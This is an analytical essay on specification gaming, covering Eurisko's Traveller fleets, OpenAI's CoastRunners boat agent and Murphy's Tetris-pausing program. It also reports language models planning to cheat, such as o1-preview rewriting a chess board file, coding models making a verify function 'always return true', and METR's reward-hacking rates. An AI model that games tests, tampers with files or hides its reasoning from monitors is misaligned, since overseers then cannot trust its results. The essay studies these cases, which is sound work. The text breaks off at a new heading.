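| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Armed fuel tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Surviving when other ships could not |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Unclear |

The listed prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget. With a 20% discount on every ship after the first of its class, the total would be 0.998 trillion, so the list probably gives prices before a quantity discount. Such a discount would also have made a fleet of 75 identical ships more attractive.

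The Eurisko-class ships had heavy armour and many small missile batteries. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post that decodes the list, each was a hollowed-out asteroid, which made a cheap hull. Players in a forum discussion with Spinward Flow disagree about whether these ships mainly absorbed enemy fire or also supplied most of the firepower.

Lenat describes a typical battle against twenty large ships. In the first exchange, the enemy sank about 15 of his 96 ships and lost 5 of its own. After the second, he had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After the fourth, he had 46 and the enemy had 1, which it lost in the fifth.

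Pete explains this result with Lanchester's law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at any enemy. The model measures a side's strength as

strength = e × n²

where n is the number of units and e is the number of enemies that one unit destroys per round. In the first exchange, each large ship sank 15/20, or 0.75, of an opponent, and each of Lenat's ships sank 5/96, or about 0.05. The enemy's strength was therefore 0.75 × 20² = 300, and Lenat's was (5/96) × 96² = 480. One large ship was over 14 times as effective as one of Lenat's, but his fleet was 4.8 times as large, and squaring that gives an advantage of 23. The model also predicts the second exchange almost exactly, though both sides then lost ships faster than it suggests.

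Parts of the fleet's design exploited how the rules assigned damage. Most of the ships carried a single laser, which Lenat says was there only to absorb hits. Hans Rancke-Madsen, a player on the mailing list, independently suspected that the weak extra weapons served as armour. He explained that under the original rules, the defender chose which system within a category a hit destroyed, so a player could give up a useless laser to save something better.

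Lenat gives another example, involving crew losses. A hit reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. None of the 1981 ship classes with a recorded crew has 101 people aboard, so this design may come from a simulation or from the 1982 fleet.

Eurisko's oddest ship began as an accident in one simulation, when a small lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet because the enemy's weapons could not hit it. The program then included such ships in its designs and looked for a ship that could destroy them. It found a slow, poorly protected ship with a powerful guidance computer and a single large gun that was easy to aim.

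According to Lenat, the lifeboat decided the final without firing a shot. His opponent had a similar armoured fleet but no fast ships. Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave only the fast ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it and start again, as many times as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

One objection to this story is that the tournament rules counted a fleet with no working weapons as defeated. But the published list gives each Wasp a missile battery, so a surviving Wasp would have been armed, although Johnson calls it unarmed. The list also gives the Wasp heavy armour, whereas the lifeboat in Lenat's simulation had none. Critics also dispute whether large ships could have hit a Wasp, and the list does not settle this.

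### The 1982 fleet and its own damaged ships

Game Designers' Workshop changed the rules after the first tournament. It prohibited repairs, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the 1982 contest, and that he could not have designed a new fleet so quickly the year before. By 1982, Eurisko already had its general heuristics about the game.

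The publisher had probably planned one of the differences between the two years in advance, rather than introducing it in response to Lenat. According to *Note to Self*, the game's booklet gave conditions for the 1981, 1982 and 1983 tournaments, and these apparently raised the technology level by one each year.

Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour or large weapons, even though the new rules made large weapons much cheaper. Lenat says that a ship with almost no defence, designed with the "nearly extreme" heuristic, played a key part, and that the final again ended when the opponent resigned without firing.

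Lenat's 1983 companion paper adds the detail that people repeat most often. One loophole opened by the new rules involved a damaged ship firing on itself and sinking so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. The design resembles the result of a heuristic called R7, which suggested taking any operation on two things of the same kind and trying it on one thing twice. An attack normally involves one ship firing on another, so R7 would suggest having a ship fire on itself.

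Pete suggests that this helped because a more agile fleet had a better chance of choosing the range for the next round, and a fleet built for close combat would need that choice. One crippled ship could lower the whole fleet's agility and lose it the advantage. Pete calls this explanation speculation because neither he nor *Note to Self* could find a list of the 1982 ships.

Players who have read the standard rulebooks find nothing that lets a ship scuttle itself or fire on its own side. One critic concludes that Lenat invented the story of the self-sinking ship, while Pete suspects that a referee allowed the move on the day. The story can't be verified without the 1982 tournament rules, which might settle the question.

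### What people other than Lenat recorded

The best independent evidence is a report in issue 10 of the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the game publisher's magazine. Mark Clark, who had a copy, told the mailing list that it printed Lenat's fleet and confirmed his win at Origins in 1981. Lenat cites the same report in his 1983 paper. The report called the fleet the "most unique" but, according to Clark, did not mention a computer. It is therefore evidence that Lenat won with this fleet, but not that Eurisko designed it.

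The mailing list also shows how unreliable players' memories were after fourteen years. Two of them told Munn that the magazine had never published the fleet, and another remembered an article in which all the fleet's ships were identical. Clark checked his copy of the magazine and corrected them.

Lenat writes that the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, and in *Engines of Creation* Eric Drexler calls Lenat and Eurisko the national champion. But according to *Note to Self*, there were three Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments that year, each with a different winner, and no play-off. Lenat won the one at Origins. *Note to Self* expresses the view that he would have beaten the other two winners, who had conventional fleets, but nobody tested this.

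The evidence for the 1982 victory is weaker, though Lenat probably did win. He reported it in a journal when the organisers and his opponents could easily have contradicted him, and even a harsh critic who has studied the rules accepts both wins. But the players who discuss the second tournament cite no convention record or magazine report of it, and their descriptions of the fleet come from Lenat.

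### Sixty per cent Lenat

Almost all the evidence that Eurisko found the designs comes from Lenat, who also says he guided it. He left the program running overnight on one or more Xerox computers. Each morning he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He therefore credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

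He did not measure these percentages. In the same passage he writes that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. The 60% seems to cover the rest of the work, such as entering the rules and catching mistakes that would have wasted a lot of computer time. But his approval affected which heuristics survived, so the designs are not purely the program's work, even if he never drew a ship himself.

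One player in Pete's discussion reads Lenat's paper as implying that the external fuel tanks were Lenat's idea, not Eurisko's. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that even 40% is too much credit for Eurisko, since Lenat was promoting his software. Testing this would require a comparison that Lenat doesn't report, between runs by Eurisko alone, by Eurisko with a person deleting its mistakes, and by a person with only the battle simulator.

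The figure of some 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes, comes from Johnson. He doesn't say where he got the total, but he had interviewed Lenat. The figure is possible, though the time was short. Lenat's paper reproduces the program's entry for energy guns, a type of weapon in the game, and shows that he typed it in on 4 June 1981, a month before the contest. Even at two minutes each, 10,000 battles would take 333 of the month's roughly 720 hours.

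In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat gives the computing time as about 500 hours, which would allow an average of three minutes per battle. The 1983 paper gives 1,300 hours, presumably because it includes the work on the second fleet. The three figures are consistent if most battles were short, but all three probably come from one person.

### Whether to believe the rest

Sceptics point out that Lenat never released Eurisko's code. A Traveller player reported in 2024 that the people working on the recovered program had promised to release the Traveller material. There is no known published attempt to reproduce the winning fleet.

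Sceptics add that Lenat's story changed. In 2009 Malcolm Gladwell published a version in *The New Yorker*, based on Lenat's recollections, in which the program built a huge number of tiny, defenceless ships with powerful weapons. This contradicts the printed 1981 list, which is better evidence and shows heavily armoured ships of 11,100 tons. Lenat may have mixed up his two fleets, since the 1982 ships had no armour, but that would not explain the powerful weapons, because he wrote in 1983 that neither fleet relied on large weapons.

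Lenat's account of H59 also varied, but only slightly. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, published a year before the 1983 paper, the rule adds its name to valuable concepts, as in Johnson's version, and does so just before the program assigns credit and blame.

A dispute over AM, Lenat's earlier mathematics program, is another reason for caution. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argue that AI researchers often build large, impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs contain. They use AM as their example and describe its techniques as "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

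Lenat and Brown answered in the same journal. They said that most of the difficulties were miscommunications, but that the most serious came from heuristics missing from the published account. They also attributed AM's success to the close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in. Small changes to a short piece of Lisp often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Lenat had already written in 1983 that, seen this way, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

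Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM had produced interesting and novel behaviour, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to learn why it succeeded and failed. He added that AM was not unusual in this.

This evidence shows that Lenat's description of a program could omit information a reader needed to judge what the program had contributed, but it doesn't show that he invented the Traveller story. For the tournaments, the missing information is a record of what he deleted and rewarded each morning.

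Defenders of the story reply that a newcomer's two victories need explaining. Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game before the 1981 tournament. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so a player with an even chance in every match would win one tournament in 64 and two in a row once in 4,096 attempts. That makes luck a poor explanation, especially against devoted players.

The wins don't show that Eurisko needed its most unusual ability, changing its own heuristics. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that the wins reveal more about the game than about the program. If fleet design decides nearly every battle, anyone who can simulate thousands of battles has a large advantage over people who play them by hand. A commenter there adds that many entrants probably approached the contest as role-players, while Lenat cared only about winning.

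A programmer could test this explanation fairly easily by giving an ordinary evolutionary algorithm the 1981 rules and Lenat's starting fleet. If it also arrived at a swarm of armoured missile ships with a few agile survivors, Eurisko's more elaborate methods were probably unnecessary. If it kept producing fleets of twenty giant ships, Lenat's account of what the program contributed would be more convincing.

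### The threat to end the contest

Popular retellings end with the organisers threatening to cancel the tournament if Eurisko won again. Johnson got this from Lenat, who said in 1984 that the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again" and would discontinue the contests if he entered and won in 1983. Lenat said he did not want that to happen, so he withdrew.

Lenat did not mention a threat in his 1983 paper, which he last revised in October 1982. He described the rule changes planned for the next tournament and wrote that he looked forward to the new challenge. The omission makes an ultimatum at the 1982 tournament itself unlikely, but it does not contradict what he told Johnson, because the organisers may have approached him later.

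A critic recalls online discussions in which people involved in running the tournament denied the threat, but gives no quotation or link. The critic also asks why the organisers would threaten to cancel their own event when they could have barred Lenat or banned computer assistance. The claim therefore rests on one witness with a stake in the story, and the denial rests on the critic's memory of old forum posts. The organisers may well have discouraged Lenat from returning, but the exact threat can't be verified.

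Some retellings nevertheless go further than Lenat's own account. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* says that Lenat was eventually banned for violating the spirit of the game, a stronger claim than any Lenat made to Johnson. On the mailing list, Django Upton recalled concluding, after reading Drexler's book, that Eurisko was the reason the tournaments had stopped so soon. But Lenat said he withdrew so that the tournaments could continue.

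### How Lenat disappears from the victory

Johnson quotes the 60/40 division of credit in full, but near the top of the article he writes that Eurisko "easily won" the tournament, with "some help from its inventor". A reader who stopped there would think Lenat had played a minor part. Lenat's own paper also encourages this impression, because it repeatedly refers to Eurisko's fleet and Eurisko's victory before it divides the credit.

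On LessWrong's wiki page about Eurisko, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write that Lenat checked the program in the morning and "occasionally" removed errors or unpromising heuristics, or added new heuristics. Lenat describes culling the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time. The wiki page then credits Eurisko with using its heuristics to create the 1982 fleet.

Drexler is more careful and writes of "Lenat and EURISKO" throughout the passage that Munn quotes. He also says that the other contestants laughed at the fleet. Lenat similarly reports that experienced players jeered at both fleets.

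Lenat used Eurisko to explore thousands of designs and corrected it every morning, which was impressive. Retellings that leave him out make the achievement seem much more mysterious, as if the program had taught itself a complex game and beaten every human, which would have been extraordinary in 1981.

### Legal designs and specification gaming

Whether the fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose objective is used. Lenat says his goal was to win the tournament, not to make discoveries about real warfare, so Eurisko did what he wanted. The organisers had written the rules with more conventional fleets in mind, and Lenat reports that they were chagrined when a "bizarre" one won. By their objective, the fleet scored well without being the kind they wanted to reward.

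Specification gaming usually follows the rules as written, so the designs could be legal and still count as specification gaming. A better test is whether a feature would still make sense if the rules described combat more accurately. The swarm of armoured ships does fairly well, since greater numbers can defeat better weapons in many kinds of combat. The runner-up brought a similar but less extreme fleet, and Pete thinks the core of Lenat's design respected both the letter and the spirit of the rules.

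Pete considers the lifeboat "way over the line". The lifeboat depended on a rule that let an entire fleet repair itself behind one ship during a battle. Banning repairs removed that advantage but didn't affect the case for a large fleet.

Players still argue about the drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. Kenneth Hagler pointed out on the mailing list that none of Lenat's ships could make an interstellar jump without them. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait about a month for the stranded fleet to run out of fuel. This weakness would be disastrous in a long campaign but didn't matter in a single battle. One player in Pete's discussion says the tanks violated the principle of the contest. Another replies that the fleet only had to be able to reach the battle, and that organisers who want more than that should put it in the rules. The organisers banned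 the tanks for 1983.

The crew of 101 is the clearest case. If a navy had designed real warships using the same rules, Eurisko would have recommended adding two sailors to protect a ship from the effects of a direct hit.

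## The boat race agent and what it means to say it cheated

The Traveller tournament's rules rewarded a different kind of fleet from the one its organisers wanted. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a browser game about boat racing. The agent drove in circles instead of finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported this on 21 December 2016 in a short blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*.

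### What Clark and Amodei reported

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game doesn't directly reward progress round the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to OpenAI, it still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

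Clark and Amodei don't give either average. They also don't say how many people played, how good they were, or whether anyone had asked them to win the race or to collect points. If the people were racing, the figure doesn't show that the agent was better than people at collecting points, because people with that goal might have found the lagoon too.

The post also leaves out the learning algorithm, how long training and each run lasted, and how many times OpenAI trained an agent on the game. A reader can't tell whether most agents ended up in the lagoon or only the one in the video. Clark and Amodei link to the game and to Universe, the software that connected the agent to the game, but published no code for the agent.

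Amodei added details seven months later in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). Universe let a learning program play thousands of Flash games in a browser through the pixels on the screen. The targets in CoastRunners gave the boat points and "turbo", which made it go faster. The team couldn't change how the game awarded points. Amodei called looping "the correct solution" because it earns the most points.

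### When looping pays more than finishing

An example with invented numbers shows how the two ways of playing compare. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, and a good racer hits them all and finishes in 72 seconds. The racer then has 4,000 points and can earn no more. A boat in the lagoon completes a circle every 6 seconds and hits three targets each time, earning 300 points per circle.

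| Length of run | Points from finishing | Points from looping |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| 84 seconds | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| 96 seconds | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| 10 minutes | 4,000 | 30,000 |

Racing earns about 56 points a second and looping earns 50, but racing stops earning points at the finish line. Looping scores lower than racing in a 72-second run, 20 percent higher in a 96-second run and more than seven times as high in a 10-minute run. If the real game worked like this, the 20 percent in OpenAI's post would depend heavily on how long each run lasted.

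It could also depend on how much the learning algorithm valued later points. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount future rewards, which means that they maximise

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the first second, r₁ the reward in the next, and γ is a number below 1. Suppose that runs have no time limit and that both boats earn their points at an even rate. With γ = 0.99, racing has a return of about 2,860 and looping has 5,000. With γ = 0.95, racing has about 1,080 and looping has 1,000. The two are equal when γ⁷² = 0.1, or γ ≈ 0.969. An algorithm that discounted more steeply than that would favour the racer.

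A bonus for crossing the finish line could have the same effect. In the 96-second run, any bonus above 800 points would make racing the better choice, but in the 10-minute run the bonus would have to exceed 26,000. In all these versions, whether the same learning procedure leads to racing or looping depends on a number set by the programmers or the game's makers.

### From "despite" to "so it could"

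Some of the loaded language comes from the original post. Clark and Amodei write that a badly specified reward can encourage an agent to "subvert its environment" by putting reward signals above "other measures of success". This suggests that the agent had other measures and neglected them, but the score was its only one. They also hope for goals that AI agents can't "misinterpret", but the boat agent's behaviour fitted its reward exactly. Clark and Amodei themselves explain that the researchers had misjudged the score.

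Amodei made a similar slip when he told Wiblin that the boat is "trying to" finish the race as fast as possible, which is a human player's aim. A listener could conclude that OpenAI had told the agent to win and that it disobeyed, but according to the post, OpenAI trained the agent on the score.

The boat reached a wider public in August 2017, when Amodei demonstrated it to a reporter for The New York Times' *Teaching AI Systems to Behave*. The article compares his research to a parent "teaching a child right from wrong". The comparison helps explain the remedy, in which people guide the learning system, but it also makes the circling boat look like a naughty child. In Net Literacy's *From OpenAI Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), the agent had learned how to beat humans by 20 percent "when it cheated". OpenAI's post includes the 20 percent figure but does not use the verb "cheat".

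Clark's retelling, given at a conference almost nine years after the original post, made the biggest change to the motive attributed to the boat. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the boat drives through a "high-score barrel", bounces off some walls and sets itself on fire "so it could" run over the barrel again. Clark adds that the boat "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" to get its high score.

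The 2016 post says the boat scored well *despite* catching fire, which makes the fire a handicap or a side effect, while the speech makes it a means to an end. Clark may only have meant that the boat kept going through the flames, and someone who had watched the agent might know things the post leaves out. But he doesn't mention any new evidence, and other details in the speech are different too. The three targets become one barrel, and the lagoon becomes the centre of the course.

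OpenAI could have tested the idea by training an agent on a version of the game in which boats don't burn, but Clark and Amodei report no such test. If that agent had circled the same way and scored as much, the fire would have been a by-product. If it had scored less, fire would have contributed to the score, though that still wouldn't show that the original agent caught fire on purpose.

Other retellings change the scene more than the motive. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, titled *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, describes CoastRunners as "a plane racing game" in which the AI "flew circles around an island", although it also reproduces the opening of OpenAI's post. In a 2025 talk, Laidlaw said that the boat collects points "by crashing into the wall repeatedly", but the points came from the targets. The web post *AI Will Cheat to Win* puts the loop near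 the start of the course, but OpenAI doesn't say where on the course the lagoon is.

Rogero describes the boat as collecting "powerups", as does Aibrary in a summary of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. That word doesn't appear in the original post, but it fits Amodei's remark about turbo.

It is harder to tell whether the agent could have won the race from the lagoon. Meigs writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts* that the game doesn't require a player to cross the finish line to win, so the agent "didn't bother with that nicety". Clark and Amodei explain how the game awards points but not how it picks a winner. The website for JoriGames' *Coast Runners* tells players to reach the finish line first, though that may be a different version from the one the agent played. Either way, "didn't bother" implies that the agent had considered finishing, which OpenAI doesn't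 report.

Broadview Press's *Case Study*, which accompanies a 2025 textbook, stays close to the original. It includes the fire, crashes and wrong turns, the agent's 20 percent lead over human players, and the researchers' mistaken assumption about the score. Its main error is to call CoastRunners an Atari game, probably because many well-known reinforcement learning experiments used Atari games. It says that the agent "discovered" it could stay in the lagoon. In ordinary speech, a person who discovers something then knows it, but the word can also mean only that a search arrived there. "Decided not to race" and "realised it could cheat" cannot be read that way.

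### Three claims that "cheated" can make

A person who says that the boat cheated may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- The behaviour raised the score without achieving what the designers wanted.
- The agent represented the designers' goal in some form and departed from it.
- The agent acted in order to mislead someone.

OpenAI's post supports the claim about the score, since it reports that the agent outscored human players without finishing the race. That is enough to count as specification gaming. It also fits Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking if ordinary human racing is the reference policy. People hit targets as they advance, so their points and progress rise together, but in the lagoon the agent scored points without advancing.

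The claim that the agent knew the goal has no such support. A second laboratory might want a boat to circle in a lagoon and hit targets, perhaps to test its steering. If it trained an agent on the same game, with the same score and the same random numbers, the two agents would receive identical pixels and rewards, so they would learn identical policies. Only the first laboratory would say its agent cheated, because the second wanted this behavior. Neither agent would have had any way to learn what its designers wanted.

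Even if this argument is right, the agent's network may have encoded where the targets were, when they would reappear or even where the finish line was, since it could learn all of that from the screen. But it could represent the finish line without representing that people wanted the boat to cross it.

Designers can let their wishes affect training by using human feedback, one of the remedies in OpenAI's post. Amodei described a working version to Wiblin. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predictions instead of a fixed score. The two laboratories would then train their agents differently, because one would prefer clips of racing and the other clips of circling.

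The post also contains no evidence that the agent tried to mislead anyone. The boat circled in full view, the score on the screen was correct, and Clark and Amodei do not report that it behaved differently when someone was watching. The researchers had wrongly believed that a high score meant a finished race, but they believed this before they trained the agent.

In its everyday sense, cheating also involves breaking a rule. The agent used the ordinary controls and scored points in the way the game's makers had programmed. The people watching assumed that a boat should race, but the game had no such rule.

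### Dennett's test and McDermott's warning

One can still defend talk of what the boat "wanted", and the best-known defence is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares this stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material state and the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of how it is built or programmed. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

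*The Intentional Stance*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that Dennett counts a thing as an intentional system if treating it as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour successfully and more efficiently than other methods. Whether it "really" has them does not matter for this test. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay, applies the idea to AI safety and suggests that people stop debating whether future systems will "be agents".

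Dennett's method works on the boat only if the predictor attributes the right desire to it. OpenAI in effect expected an agent that wanted to finish the race, and was wrong. Assuming that the agent wanted points gives a much better prediction. Anyone who assumed this and knew about the three targets could have predicted that the boat would stay in the lagoon, without knowing anything about neural networks.

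Even "it wants points" may not predict what the agent would do if the course changed. Suppose OpenAI had moved the three targets to another part of the course after training. An agent that wanted points and could see the change would go to the new place, but a fixed policy that had only learned to turn at certain spots might keep circling in an empty lagoon. The design stance would then give the better prediction. The post mentions no such experiment, so the phrase is a good summary of what the agent did in training and a guess about what it would do elsewhere.

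Saying "It wants to fool the researchers" doesn't predict any further behaviour that anyone observed, as with the parcel arm and its engineer. So Dennett's defence covers some intentional descriptions of the boat but not others.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott worried about what such words do to the people who use them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he criticised "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that programmers give to parts of their own programs. Jocelyn Paine wrote in a summary with the same title (Paine, 2009) that these names describe what you would like the program to do, not what it does. McDermott recommended calling the main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Until the programmer has done that, using the name "UNDERSTAND"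 is "merely begging the question".

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) found that the habit persisted 45 years later. One of her examples is a remark by David Silver, who led research on the Go program AlphaGo, that AlphaGo did not think it would win until near the end of a game. Mitchell argues that even when experts use such words as shorthand and know better, the words can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

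McDermott was writing about flattering names, and "cheat", though an insult, flatters the agent's intelligence, because a cheat has to understand the game well enough to know what fair play would be. His remedy of using a meaningless label works just as well here. If we call the boat's behaviour B34, the evidence shows only that B34 is a loop through three targets that earns more points than racing. Anyone who wants to call B34 cheating needs evidence for the rest of what the word means, including that the agent knew what fair play would be. The same exercise raises problems for some of the field's standard terms, including "reward" and "agent", which also come from talk about people and animals.

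McDermott and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. Dennett allows mental words such as "wants" when they improve predictions, and McDermott asks for proof before anyone relies on them. The claim that the agent "wants points" can meet both standards if someone runs the experiment with the moved targets, but the claim that it "knew it was supposed to race" meets neither.

### When a model writes down its plan

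In the 2025 speech, Clark said there is no difference between the boat and a language model trying to optimise a confusing reward for being helpful. This is fair as a point about badly specified scores. But an observer can find out much more about a language model's intent than about the boat's, because the model can receive the designers' wishes in words and can write out its reasoning before it acts.

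Researchers tested this in early 2025 by having language models play chess against a strong chess program. Each model had a scratchpad, a text box where it could reason before each move. An excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes a game that OpenAI's o1-preview was losing. The model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that recorded the pieces' positions, which gave it a dominant position and forced its opponent to resign. Over hundreds of trials, o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek R1 11%.

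The boat race agent produced nothing like that sentence, which separates winning from winning fairly. The model that wrote it had therefore represented the distinction people care about before it made the illegal move. This is evidence that the model represented a goal other than the one it pursued, but it is weaker evidence of disobedience, because the model was arguing that its instructions didn't require a fair win. The sentence also doesn't mention deceiving anyone.

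The second case is closer to passing a test without doing the work. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models being trained on programming tasks, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2025. One model considered making the "analyze" function worthless and wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Another, whose reasoning ended with "Let's hack," noted that the tests only ran the main program and checked what it returned, and planned to report success immediately when the input was empty.

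These plans name the check and describe how to satisfy it without doing the task. Someone who saw only the finished code might think a function that always returns true was a result of incompetence, but the written plan makes that explanation much less likely.

There are good reasons not to treat such text as a confession. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to see a mind behind any text that resembles human communication, as people see faces in clouds. Language models learn from human writing, in which programmers often write "let's hack" about a quick fix they consider honest. Kunvar Thaman, who recorded such rationales in a benchmark, concluded that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

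Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. According to Rogero, when developers use a monitor of that reasoning as part of the training signal, the resulting model can obscure its reasoning and still exploit the test. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't cheat, but a stated plan to cheat is better evidence that it did, especially when the model wrote the plan before acting and then carried out the same unusual steps.

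Changing what a model is told provides a check that doesn't depend on reading its reasoning. The evaluation group METR varied the instructions for a programming task in 2025, and Rogero reprints the results. With the original prompt, the model exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. The rate was 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". Rogero doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences between these rates may be due to chance.

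No one could have run that experiment on the boat agent, because it had no way to receive a request. METR's model received one and mostly continued as before. That result alone doesn't show whether the model understood the request and disregarded it or the words had little effect on it. But Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention such an instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it. For those models, there is good evidence that they represented the designers' goal and departed from it.

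A 2026 experiment by Axel Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, comes closer to testing what a model aims at. They gave OpenAI's model o3 extra training to instil assumptions about what users, developers and an automatic grader preferred, then looked at cases in which human instructions conflicted with the grader. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. The boat also followed its score instead of its designers' wishes, but Højmark and colleagues could change what o3 had learned about the grader and see whether its behaviour changed.

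*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, under many philosophical theories, language agents would have beliefs and desires. These agents are systems that hold their goals and plans as English sentences. One exception is a theory that requires a system's inner workings to resemble human psychology. Someone who holds that theory can still accept that o1-preview's plan predicted its next move.

Intent to mislead is the hardest of the three claims to establish, even with a scratchpad. A function that always returns true gives the testing program a false result, and the model planned to produce that result. But its plan doesn't mention a person who will read the result and believe it. Evidence of intent to mislead would be a plan to hide the shortcut from a reviewer, or a model that took the shortcut less often when it had reason to think someone would read the code.

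## The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs. One analyses a recording of a person playing a game and makes a guess about what winning means, and the other plays the game using that guess. The boat race agent, by contrast, trained on a score that the game supplied. The paper reports the programs' results on seven games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console. In Tetris, the playing program stacked the pieces so badly that it was about to lose, then paused the game and left it paused.

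Most retellings say in one sentence that the program paused the game to avoid losing. That is roughly what happened, but it omits what kind of program it was and what its author had asked it to do.

### How learnfun decides what counts as winning

Tom Murphy VII called his two programs learnfun and playfun. Both use only the console's 2,048 bytes of main memory, not its picture or sound. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. NES games usually store values such as the score and the number of lives in fixed places in this memory. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some of these numbers go up.

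A person first plays the game briefly in an emulator, software that imitates the console. For Super Mario Bros., Murphy recorded 4,000 frames, a little over a minute of play. Learnfun then looks for bytes whose values rose during the recording. A single byte is often not enough to track progress. Mario's progress, for example, is given by a world number and a level number, and when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1.

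Murphy therefore used lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary compares words. The first entry decides, and the second matters only if the first entries are equal. For two bytes,

(a₁, a₂) < (b₁, b₂) if a₁ < b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ < b₂

Suppose learnfun has four snapshots of memory from a recording.

| Snapshot | World byte | Level byte |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
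| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Learnfun builds an ordering one byte at a time. It can start with the world byte, which never falls and rises once, between B and C. The level byte can't go first, because it falls there, but it can go second. The world byte already orders B before C, so Learnfun only needs to check A against B and C against D, and the level byte rises in both cases. The (world, level) pair therefore rises at every step: (1, 3) < (1, 4) < (2, 1) < (2, 2).

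The program keeps adding bytes to an ordering until no remaining byte qualifies, choosing at random when several qualify. The bytes in an ordering can be unrelated. A counter that rises regardless of what the player does can qualify as easily as the score.

Because a single ordering may be useless, learnfun makes many of them, some from the whole recording and others from short stretches or widely spaced frames. It weights each ordering by the fraction of its distinct values that it rose through between the first frame and the last. An ordering that starts a tenth of the way up its range and finishes nine tenths of the way up gets a weight of 0.8, and one that finishes lower than it started gets 0.

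### How playfun chooses its buttons

The NES controller has eight buttons, which allow 256 combinations on every frame, most of them pointless. To narrow the choice, learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into pieces ten frames long, about a sixth of a second, which Murphy calls motifs. Playfun strings motifs together at random, favouring those that were common in the recording.

Playfun can save the state of the emulated game, try some buttons and then restore the saved state. It keeps 40 possible sequences of future button presses, each between 50 and 800 frames long, or about 1 to 13 seconds. It then repeats four steps:

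1. Take the first ten frames of each sequence as a candidate for the next move.
2. Play each candidate, followed by each of the 40 sequences in turn, which gives about 1,600 continuations.
3. Compare the memory at the end of each continuation with the memory at the start, using learnfun's weighted orderings.
4. Commit to the best candidate, replace some of the worst sequences and extend the rest with more motifs.

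A candidate's score counts only the continuations in which the values rise. Murphy reasoned that one bad continuation does no harm, since playfun doesn't have to follow it. Because of all this emulation, a fast desktop computer needed about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or less than 17 seconds of play.

### No lines, then a pause

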